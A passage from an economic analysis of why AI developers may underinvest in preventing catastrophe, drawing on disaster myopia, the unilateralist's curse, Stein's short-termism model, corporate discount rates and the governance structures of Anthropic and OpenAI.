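Psychologists have long found that people often give too much weight to small probabilities, which seems to contradict disaster myopia. But in most of those experiments, researchers told people the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) examined how people choose when they have to discover the odds themselves.

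In one experiment, 100 students made choices between two options, with small amounts of real money at stake. Half read a description of each option. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could press them as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing.

| Choice (in points) | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
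| An 80% chance of winning 4, or a certain 3 | 36% | 88% |
| A 10% chance of winning 32, or a certain 3 | 48% | 20% |

In each case, the students who learned from experience acted as if the rare outcome were less likely. They were twice as willing to risk a rare large loss, and less than half as willing to bet on a rare large win.

Much of the explanation is that participants took few samples, typically about 15 across both buttons, so 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds predict. The psychologists Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued that this sampling error could explain the result without any psychological bias. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain. The dispute matters less for AI, because no developer has a catastrophe in its sample.

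The "rare" outcomes in this experiment had probabilities of up to 20 per cent, so the results may not carry over to much smaller risks. Developers also learn both from reading experts' estimates and from releasing model after model without a catastrophe. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents may disagree about vaccines because parents read about rare side effects, while few doctors have ever seen one. Developers may likewise worry less than members of the public who have only read about the danger.

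### Insurance against floods and earthquakes

People's insurance decisions follow a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Justin Gallagher found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) that the number of Americans who buy flood insurance rises just after a flood in their community, then gradually falls back to its old level. A flood is usually little evidence of whether another will come soon, so memory seems to explain much of the change.

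The economist Howard Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,000 in earthquake-prone areas. According to Guttentag and Herring, the survey supports both of the mental shortcuts they describe. Homeowners' decisions depended on how easily they could recall a disaster, and some appeared to ignore the risk once it seemed small enough.

Most of this research is about households, but Trout cites studies of managers that find the same biases in firms. Older firms in industries that have had a catastrophe tend to manage rare risks better. Most AI developers are young firms, and their industry has never had a catastrophe.

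### How little a quiet record proves

If the risk of a catastrophe is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest yearly risk that is still compatible with a quiet record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest compatible yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
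| 148 | 2.0% |

Three quiet years are therefore compatible with a yearly risk as high as 63 per cent. There are good reasons, independent of this record, to think that the true risk is far lower. Ruling out a risk of more than 2 per cent a year from the record alone would take about 150 quiet years.

Even a long record helps only if the danger stays the same. Guttentag and Herring give the example of a plain that floods about once every 25 years. If the land and climate are stable, a few centuries of records give a good estimate of the risk. AI models change every few months, so a record of safe use from 2024 is weak evidence about a much more capable model in 2026. Records also can't include human extinction, because no one would survive to keep them.

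A manager who counts only catastrophes would ignore smaller failures, which can be more informative than quiet years. There have been many such failures. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes "one alarming announcement after another" from AI companies about the behaviour of their own systems.

### The most optimistic developer

Suppose a new kind of model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and developers would release it only if they thought the risk was below 3 per cent. Five developers each estimate the risk independently. Their estimates are right on average but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each developer has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly releasing the model, but the chance that at least one does so is 58 per cent with five developers and 82 per cent with ten.

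The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It doesn't require anyone to be selfish or biased, because the outcome depends on whoever makes the most optimistic mistake. If the five developers pooled their estimates and all followed the average, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 1 per cent. Pooling would help less if they all relied on the same flawed tests, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

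Trout thinks the AI industry is especially exposed to this problem. He imagines an idealistic founder who believes they have made superhuman AI safe, brushes off the few outsiders who know about the project, and releases it. Researchers have found that technology founders are more optimistic, more overconfident and more willing to take risks than most people. Venture capitalists encourage these traits because they make most of their money from a few huge successes. The company that builds the most powerful AI fastest is therefore likely to underestimate the danger.

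This research covers technology founders in general, so it doesn't show how the leaders of today's AI companies think. It also applies better to a start-up than to Google, which has decades of experience and a large business to protect.

### What developers say and what they spend

People in the AI industry often talk about catastrophe. Some of its leading figures have warned for years that AI might threaten humanity's existence (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley Escalates Warnings About Existential Risks of AI*). In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher went public with similar concerns, and U.S. lawmakers called for new rules (Rozen, 2026, *Lawmakers Call for New AI Rules After Anthropic Researchers' Safety Warnings*). The next month, AI insiders asked New York City's leaders for more oversight (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council*). Anthropic warned in its share prospectus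 that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

The leaders of these companies clearly know about the danger, but they could still underestimate their own part in it. Trout distinguishes myopia, which means underestimating the average risk, from optimism, which means knowing the average but believing that one's own risk is lower. A founder might believe that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but that their own company is very unlikely to be the cause. Such a founder could warn about the danger often and still spend too little on safety.

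A company that sells shares also has a legal reason to list what could go wrong, whether or not its managers are worried about it. Its spending would be better evidence of what they believe than its warnings. In the worked example, the $1 trillion firm would spend about $28 billion on safety if it thought the risk was 10 per cent. The rough estimate of safety spending by the whole industry in 2025, which is probably too high, was $17 billion.

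Developers who spend little may still believe their own warnings. They might think that more money would achieve little, fear falling behind, or count only their own losses. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model suggests that stated beliefs have some effect on decisions.

Guttentag and Herring suggest also checking whether a bank has collected information about its exposure to a disaster. If it hasn't, it has probably not thought about how likely the disaster is. The equivalent test for an AI developer is whether its managers have written down an estimate of the risk, and whether a higher estimate would stop a release. Banks that had lent heavily were slow to react to signs of trouble, perhaps because reacting would have meant admitting a mistake. Developers that have invested many billions of dollars in AI might find warnings just as hard to accept.

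### When fear goes too far

Vivid warnings could also make people overestimate the danger. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they know about a risk only from descriptions, which is how most people know about AI catastrophe, since no one has experienced one. Trout notes that people seem either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to exaggerate them greatly, and that people who worry more are less likely to ignore them.

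In the worked example, where the true risk is 2 per cent, underestimating it by a factor of ten costs almost five times as much as overestimating it by the same factor. If society thought the risk was 20 per cent, it would spend $33 billion too much on safety but reduce expected losses by $13 billion, for a net cost of about $20 billion. If society thought the risk was 0.2 per cent, it would save $33 billion on safety but expected losses would rise by $130 billion, for a net cost of about $97 billion.

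This comparison includes only the money spent on safety. Overestimating the risk could cost much more if it led governments to delay AI for years.

### Asking insurers to imagine the disaster

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the U.S. government ask insurers to estimate the losses from hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism. Each year, the Treasury describes an attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them and the government. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Running the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

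The exercise forces people to think about events that have never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. A detailed scenario could bring a neglected disaster to mind and suggest precautions against it. An AI disaster might be global and set off further disasters, so it would be harder to model than most terrorist attacks. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already study similar losses, such as those from cyberattacks, and that insuring against terrorism also looked hopeless in late 2001.

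They also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less attention to the least plausible disasters. This is less convincing, because the insurers estimate how much a scenario would cost but not how likely it is. An estimate of $240 billion, roughly the figure for one scenario involving nuclear power plants, could frighten people more if nobody tells them the odds.

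Trout argues that insurers are better than young technology companies at thinking about rare losses. European rules, for example, require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5 per cent confidence. But an insurer can meet this standard and still ignore a disaster with a yearly probability of 0.1 per cent.

Insurers may be neglecting AI as well. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that don't mention it and aren't priced for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. If an AI disaster surprised insurers, they might suddenly withdraw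 cover, as they did for terrorism after 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues warn that such a withdrawal could turn about $100 billion of direct damage into several trillion dollars of lost GDP. They also recommend adding AI disasters to the terrorism exercise.

Better estimates by insurers would change what developers believe or spend only if developers took part in the exercise, or faced higher premiums or stricter rules because of the results.

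## Short horizons of investors and managers

Managers who estimate the risk correctly may still neglect it if they expect to leave or sell their shares before anything goes wrong. Economists call this short-termism. It differs from disaster myopia because a short-termist manager can know the odds.

### Cutting what investors can't see

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) explains why managers who care about their company's share price may not plan ahead, even if investors are fully rational and the price reflects the profits they expect in all future years. Investors can't observe a company's long-term prospects directly, so they use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by cutting spending that would have paid off later. Investors would notice if a company cancelled a factory, but not if it spent a little less on looking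 after its customers.

In Stein's model, managers own shares and sell some of them each year. They will spend a dollar that investors can't see only if it brings in at least this much next year:

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

Here r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of their shares that managers sell each year, and α is how much an extra $1 of earnings this year raises investors' forecast of earnings in each later year.

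Suppose that r is 10 per cent, π is 5 per cent and α is one half, and, for simplicity, that the managers own the whole company. Cutting $1 of unseen spending gives them $1 more now. It also raises investors' forecasts by 50 cents a year for ever, which adds $5 to the company's value and earns the managers another 25 cents on the shares they sell. Next year they bear only 95 per cent of the cost of the cut. They will therefore keep a dollar of unseen spending only if it brings in at least $1.45 next year, although anything above $1.10 would be good for the company.

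| Shares sold each year | Return needed if investors ignore this year's earnings (α = 0) | Return needed if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| 5% | $1.16 | $1.45 |
| 20% | $1.38 | $2.75 |

Investors expect the cuts and allow for them when they value the shares, so managers gain nothing overall. But a manager who stopped cutting would report lower earnings, and investors would think the company had become weaker. Everybody would be better off if managers didn't cut and investors trusted them not to, but any manager could then gain by cutting in secret.

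Managers can feel the same pressure without planning to sell. Stein points out that they may fear a takeover, need to raise money by issuing new shares, or receive pay that depends on the share price. Each has the same effect as a higher π.

### Why prevention is an extreme case

Safety work at an AI developer is hard for investors to see. A company's accounts may show how much it spent on research, but not how long its staff spent looking for dangerous behaviour in a model.

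In Stein's model, the cost of a cut shows up in the next year's earnings. The harm from cutting prevention may never show up, because the most likely result is that nothing happens, just as when prevention works. Suppose a developer skips some tests, which raises its earnings every year but adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. There is about a 95 per cent chance that the added risk will do no harm in the first five years. In that case, the developer's managers will look more efficient than their careful rivals throughout those years.

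### Leaving before the risk matures

Many people at an AI developer will own its shares for only a few years. Start-up employees in the United States commonly earn their shares over four years, and venture capital funds usually aim to return their investors' money within about ten years.

Suppose the 2 per cent risk in the worked example is spread evenly over 20 years, and managers care only about what happens before they leave. At a $1 trillion developer, they would spend nothing on prevention unless they expected to stay more than about 14 years. At a $2.2 trillion developer, the threshold would be about six and a half years.

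Short horizons can lead to underpricing to the extent that buyers of a developer's shares can't see how much risk it is running. The old objection to blaming short horizons is that people who sell early still care about what comes later, because the buyers do. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a shareholder doesn't have to wait until a modernised factory makes money, since the price rises as soon as investors learn of the plan. Likewise, if buyers could see the developer's risk, they would pay less for its shares, and a manager who left after a year would bear the cost of 20 years of danger.

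Short tenures also matter less if the danger is close. In the scenario Gan uses, AI overtakes the best human experts within 18 months. Most of a developer's current employees would still work there, and they could not yet sell many of their shares. The argument from short horizons is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to become dangerous slowly.

### Evidence from executives and companies

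The best-known evidence comes from a survey of more than 400 executives. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports that 78 per cent would sacrifice long-term value for smoother earnings. A news report, *Survey Finds Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor Decisions*, adds that 401 finance executives answered in writing in late 2003 and another 20 gave interviews. To meet an earnings target, more than half would delay a project they knew to be profitable, and about 80 per cent would cut research, advertising or maintenance, even though this could hurt the company later.

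In Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, Rajgopal said that finance chiefs dislike the system but have to "play the game or risk losing their jobs". The survey is good evidence that the pressure exists, since few people would invent such an unflattering answer. It is weaker evidence of damage, because most of those who admitted to a sacrifice said it would be small.

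In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist matched listed U.S. companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry, assuming that private companies with few owners face less pressure for quick results. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to good opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts. But private companies differ from listed ones in other ways, and almost none resembles a trillion-dollar company.

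In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023), Stephen Terry studied how pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts affects the whole economy. Companies that narrowly met the forecasts had slower growth in research spending than others, which suggests that some had cut research to reach the target. Using a model fitted to these data, Terry estimated that the pressure lowers economic growth by roughly 0.05 percentage points a year and people's welfare by about 1 per cent. The pressure also does some good by stopping managers from wasting money on projects they happen to like.

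Stein describes a case that fits the theory unusually well. Analog Devices, a semiconductor company, began investing in small technology firms in 1980. Those firms' losses didn't reduce its reported earnings until 1985, when a new accounting standard required the company to count them. Its investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing quickly. One company is weak evidence, and Stein calls for a broader study.

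### Doubts that the problem is large

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argues that critics have complained about corporate short-termism since about 1980, but the harm they predicted has not appeared. If U.S. companies had neglected the future for decades, their profits should have collapsed by now, but they have stayed high. Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, makes a similar case in *Missing the Target* (2022), pointing out that research spending has grown relative to the U.S. economy and that investment has also been weak in countries whose companies depend less on the stock market.

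This is strong evidence against the idea that short-termism has crippled American business, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because neglecting prevention raises profits until a disaster happens. We would expect forty years of high profits from companies that took sensible precautions, and also from companies that ignored a 1 per cent yearly risk of disaster and were lucky.

Roe's other objection, that many harms blamed on short-termism are externalities, matters more for AI. A company that planned for the next century might still pollute if the pollution mainly harmed other people. In the worked example, short horizons could reduce a $1 trillion developer's safety spending from $4.7 billion to nothing, but they can't explain the $66 billion shortfall that remains even if the owners plan to keep the company forever.

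### Patience about profits and patience about prevention

AI investors appear to have long horizons, since they have funded years of losses in the hope of distant profits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its owners won't know for a long time whether those contracts were wise.

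Economists had this argument in the 1980s about Genentech, a young biotechnology company with a high share price. Stein replied that investors learn little from the current earnings of a company whose main product doesn't exist yet. In the model, α is then close to zero, which removes most, but not all, of the pressure to cut unseen spending, as the table shows. Managers who sell 20 per cent of their shares each year still demand $1.38 for every dollar they spend, because the buyers of those shares will bear part of the cost.

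Investors who ignore earnings may be watching another measure, such as growth. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that must choose between faster growth and higher profit margins, and investors who shift their attention between the two. Managers have a reason to favour whichever measure investors are watching. Investors in AI developers mostly watch growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. When early figures put the rise at 45 per cent, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called it "not good growth" and noted that traders on prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4 per cent.

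An early investor in an AI company can sell at a gain long before the company makes money, because signed contracts and better models raise its value along the way. Work to prevent a catastrophe has no such milestones. An investor can therefore be willing to wait until 2035 for profits and still see no reason to pay for a safety test that delays this year's model.

Comparing share price reactions could help distinguish investors' patience for distant profits from their patience for preventing distant harm. Suppose a developer announces a $5 billion data centre that will earn nothing until 2030, and later announces a delay for testing that will also cost $5 billion. If its shares fell only after the second announcement, investors might care less about prevention than about profits, or they might have long horizons but believe that the testing mostly protects other people. A fairer comparison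 would use precautions that mainly protect the company, such as security against the theft of its models.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's stock listing in November let many more people sell quickly. On the second day of trading, the shares fell back near the $83 offer price before closing at $88.91, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune that they fell below the offer price within a week, before recovering strongly. Some of this movement may have been noise. *Shareholder Trading Practices* warns that such noise could raise a company's cost of capital, and with it the return managers demand from long-term projects.

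Anthropic will probably have to keep investors happy for years. Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, about 13 per cent of its commitments. Growing revenue could cover much of the rest, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand when it filed. But if it needs to sell more shares, its managers will care about the share price at that moment. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

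Anthropic's quarterly results will also make the cost of caution easier to see than the benefit. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. If longer testing had delayed a model and reduced that quarter's sales by 5 per cent, with expenses unchanged, the loss would have been about $1.4 billion.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic used about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page prospectus to warn investors of risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that its models do a growing share of its safety research and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. In Stein's model, such warnings would not change managers' incentives unless investors could also see what the company was doing about the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down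 both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic has still shown some restraint since its listing. It announced the six-week delay to its next model only 11 days after going public. Its shares were well above the offer price that week, so investors evidently didn't abandon the company over the delay, though too much else was happening to tell what they thought of it.

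OpenAI has been preparing to follow. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI would probably publish its own prospectus before Anthropic set a price. By September, two law firms were working on its listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

Listed companies in the United States must report their results every quarter. In May, the SEC (2026), the country's securities regulator, proposed letting them report twice a year instead. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page by the campaign group Keep It Quarterly, which opposes the change, counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99 per cent of them opposed. The rule was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that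 a group of professors thought the SEC had overstated the change's benefits. Fewer reports would give managers fewer targets to hit, but investors might read more into each one, and they still wouldn't see the safety work.

### Devices meant to lengthen horizons

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh other goals alongside profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement gives directors a legal defense for taking an expensive precaution, but it doesn't specify how much weight each goal should get. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance,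 so other people whom the company endangers can't.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The seven founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the other three directors. Public shareholders have at most 49.9 per cent of those votes, so they can't replace the managers or force a sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). In Stein's terms, this almost removes the fear of a takeover, but the company still needs to raise money and its employees still want to sell their shares.

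The founders' special share disappears once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by investors to take over the board.

The trust's power is mostly indirect. It chooses directors, but Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), has seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that its trustees look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the agreement governing the trust is not public, so outsiders can't check its exact terms. Trustees serve one-year terms, which seems short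 for people meant to protect long-term interests, although they choose who serves next.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has stronger powers on paper. Stokel-Walker reports that it owns 26 per cent of the commercial company and can appoint and remove every director. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. But the chief executive normally makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough, so the committee has to be willing to intervene. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, worries that they may be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which should reduce this risk.

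A board's formal power can be hard to use when employees and investors oppose its decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over AI safety. Still, a board that tried to stop a profitable model could face the same opposition from people whose shares would lose value.

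Protecting managers from shareholders doesn't seem to ruin a company. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that went public after 1980. Those with more than one class of shares, which usually leaves the founders in control, beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may arise because stronger companies find it easier to insist on multiple share classes.

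But managers who are protected from shareholder pressure still face pressure from competitors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it can use AI to speed up its own research, and says it will slow down its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry does too. The trust can appoint directors who care about the next century, but they may still conclude that waiting six months would leave the company too far behind.

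## The gap between firms' and society's discount rates

Even a manager who never sells a share and plans to stay for life can give a distant catastrophe too little weight. Firms discount future losses at a higher rate than governments do, and a manager who acts in the owners' interest will use the firm's rate.

### How governments choose a rate

A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in ten years because its owner can invest it. At 3 per cent a year, $74 grows to $100 in ten years, so a loss of $100 in ten years counts as $74 today. In general, a loss of L after T years has a present value of

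L / (1 + r)^T

where r is the discount rate. At 12 per cent, the same $100 loss counts as only $32.

Economists who advise governments often start from a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, which measures how much less people's wellbeing counts just because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, someone with twice as much to spend gets half as much benefit from another dollar. The product ηg discounts future dollars because they will probably go to richer people.

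In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended discount rates to the British Treasury. They set δ at 0.5 per cent, η at 1.25 and g at 1.5 per cent, which gives about 2.4 per cent. They then subtracted half a percentage point because the possibility of a severe slump makes savings more valuable. After comparing the result with bond yields, surveys and foreign guidelines, they settled on 2 per cent for risk-free benefits and added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical public project. The government adopted the resulting 3 per cent rate in its 2026 Budget, down from 3.5 per cent (University of York, 2026).

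Economists disagree most about δ, because it is partly an ethical choice. The research centre CETEx wants it to be zero. Economists disagree less about the final discount rate. Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), and more than three-quarters found a risk-free rate of 2 per cent acceptable.

The United States has changed its official discount rate twice since 2023. That year, new guidance for judging regulations lowered the default from 3 to 2 per cent, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In January 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) restored the 2003 guidance, under which agencies use both 3 and 7 per cent, as the American Action Forum notes. The 3 per cent rate reflects what savers earn, and the 7 per cent rate reflects the average pre-tax return on private investment. For narrower questions,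 such as whether to lease or buy a building, the White House budget office sets a ten-year rate of 1.6 per cent (OMB, 2026). All these rates exclude inflation.

### What firms require

Companies usually approve a project only if they expect it to earn more than a required return, which serves as their discount rate. In a survey published in 1995, the economists James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found that large U.S. companies required an average return of 12.2 per cent a year after inflation.

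Surveys don't show whether executives act on what they say. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) collected the discount rates that about 3,000 companies in 20 countries mentioned in calls with financial analysts. When a company raised its rate, it invested less the following year, so the rates do seem to guide decisions.

In standard theory, a company's discount rate should equal its cost of capital, the return that its shareholders and lenders expect. Gormsen and Huber found that companies' discount rates were about 3 percentage points higher on average. A typical company in their data put its cost of capital at around 9 per cent, which implies a discount rate of about 12 per cent. In the United States, the gap grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020.

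The gap tends to be larger at companies that have little competition, face unusual risks or are short of money or organisational capacity. AI developers compete hard, which should narrow the gap, but they are also short of computing power and skilled staff. A developer that can't pursue all its good ideas may reject a safety project that would earn 10 per cent because another project would earn 20. No public data show what discount rate developers apply to safety work, or whether they calculate a return on it.

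Unlike the official rates, the rates from company calls include inflation. OMB's figures imply inflation of about 2 per cent a year, so a company that states a discount rate of 12 per cent is using a little under 10 per cent in real terms.

### A catastrophe ten years away

Suppose the catastrophe in the worked example would happen in ten years, but developers have to pay for prevention now. The loss is still $100 trillion and the starting risk is still 2 per cent. The best amount to spend is now

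(1/k) · ln(k · p0 · loss borne / (1 + r)^10)

| Discount rate | Example of its use | What a dollar of loss counts today | Best spending if the whole loss is borne | Best spending for a firm that bears $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Risk-free rate in the British review | 82 cents | $68 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 3% | Lower U.S. rate for regulations | 74 cents | $67 billion | $0.4 billion |
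| 7% | Higher U.S. rate for regulations | 51 cents | $61 billion | nothing |
| 12% | Typical large firm | 32 cents | $55 billion | nothing |

A firm that bore the whole loss but discounted it at 12 per cent would spend $55 billion, while society, discounting at 3 per cent, would spend $67 billion. The firm's spending would leave a risk of 0.045 per cent, compared with 0.019 per cent for society's. If the firm's 12 per cent rate included inflation, it would spend about $58 billion.

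The cap on the firm's loss matters much more than its higher discount rate, because the cap divides the loss that the firm considers by 100, while the higher rate divides it by only 2.3. Even at society's rate of 3 per cent, a firm that bears only $1 trillion of the loss spends $0.4 billion. The choice of δ matters even less over ten years. Cutting the social rate by half a point, as CETEx's proposal would, adds only about $0.7 billion to society's optimal spending.

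But a high discount rate can eliminate the little that a capped firm would otherwise spend. A developer worth $2.2 trillion would spend about $12 billion at a discount rate of 3 per cent and nothing at 12 per cent. These figures assume that the developer will be worth the same in ten years as it is now. If a $1 trillion firm instead grew by 12 per cent a year, it would have $3.1 trillion to lose by then. Discounted at 12 per cent, that loss is worth $1 trillion today, so the firm would spend $4.7 billion, as it did in the original example.

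Discounting also plays a small part in Gan's model of the race. Developers in the model require an 8.3 per cent cut in hazard before they accept a month's delay, and discounting directly accounts for only 0.25 points of that. If they discounted at 12 per cent a year instead of 3, discounting would account for 1 point and ignoring the risk to rivals would account for another 2. The contest for the prize would still account for more than 5 points.

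This ranking can change depending on how far away the catastrophe is. Each extra year before it happens lowers the optimal spending by about $1.6 billion at a 12 per cent discount rate, but by only $0.4 billion at 3 per cent. If the catastrophe were 44 years away, even a firm that bore the entire $100 trillion loss would spend nothing, although society should still spend about $52 billion.

### Why prevention deserves a lower rate

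A firm's cost of capital is high mainly because its ordinary projects tend to do badly when investors most need income. A data centre earns most in a boom, when its owners are already doing well, and may lose money in a slump. Fire insurance, by contrast, loses money for the average customer, but people buy it because it pays out when they have just lost their house.

A standard formula for the right discount rate is

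risk-free rate + β × (extra return on shares)

where β measures how strongly a project's returns rise and fall with the economy. Freeman and Groom put the risk-free rate at 2 per cent and the extra return on British shares at about 5 points. A data centre with a β of 2 should therefore earn 12 per cent. If β is negative, as it is for insurance, the right rate is below 2 per cent.

Preventing a survivable catastrophe is more like buying insurance than building a data centre, because a dollar of avoided loss is worth most when everyone would otherwise be poor. Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of 1.5 per cent for public projects of this kind, and give pandemic preparedness as an example. Even that rate may be too high for the worst events. If a catastrophe cut consumption by 30 per cent and η were 1.25, an extra dollar would be worth about 1.56 times as much as in normal times. Discounted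 for ten years at 2 per cent, that dollar would count as more than $1.25 today, rather than 32 cents.

A developer that applies its ordinary 12 per cent discount rate to prevention therefore hurts its own shareholders. At 2 per cent, the $2.2 trillion developer would do best to spend $13 billion on prevention instead of nothing. Firms can correct this kind of error. Gormsen and Huber report that since 2016 some of the largest energy companies have used lower rates for their renewable divisions than for the rest of the business. A developer could likewise set a separate rate for safety work.

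The comparison with insurance does not hold for extinction, because nobody would be left to need the extra dollar. Preventing extinction gives people the chance to go on living in a world that may be very rich. Shareholders would benefit financially through the profits the developer would earn if the world survives, which could be largest if AI makes the economy boom. Those profits resemble the returns on a data centre more than a payment from an insurer, so the argument above no longer justifies discounting them at a lower rate.

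The risk of extinction also makes it harder to use a standard social discount rate. The British Treasury used to add 1 percentage point to its rate for catastrophic risk, according to its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that everyone dies, future benefits are less likely to reach anyone, so it makes sense to discount them more. But a project that lowers this risk changes the discount rate itself. For the largest and most complex projects, Freeman and Groom recommend valuing the effects on people's welfare directly, much as Jones's model does, instead of relying on a standard rate.

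### Lower rates for the distant future

Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about future interest rates should lower the discount rate for distant effects. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent for ever. A dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1 per cent and about a tenth of a cent at 7 per cent. The average is 18.5 cents, which is what a single rate of 1.7 per cent would give. Nearly all of that average comes from the possibility that the rate is low, because the dollar is worth almost nothing at the high rate.

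Over ten years, the two values are 91 and 51 cents, and their average corresponds to a rate of 3.5 per cent, close to the simple average of the two rates, 4 per cent. Using 3.5 instead of 4 would raise society's best spending in the example by less than $1 billion.

Freeman and Groom tested the idea on British consumption data going back to 1830. They found that ordinary fluctuations in growth did not justify a steep decline in rates, but that the possibility of growth settling at a permanently lower level was a stronger reason for one. They recommend a rate of 3 per cent for the first 30 years, 2.5 per cent from then to year 75, and 2.25 per cent from then to year 125. A dollar lost a century from now counts as about 8 cents today on this schedule, compared with about a thousandth of a cent at a firm's rate of 12 per cent.

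### If AI makes the economy grow faster

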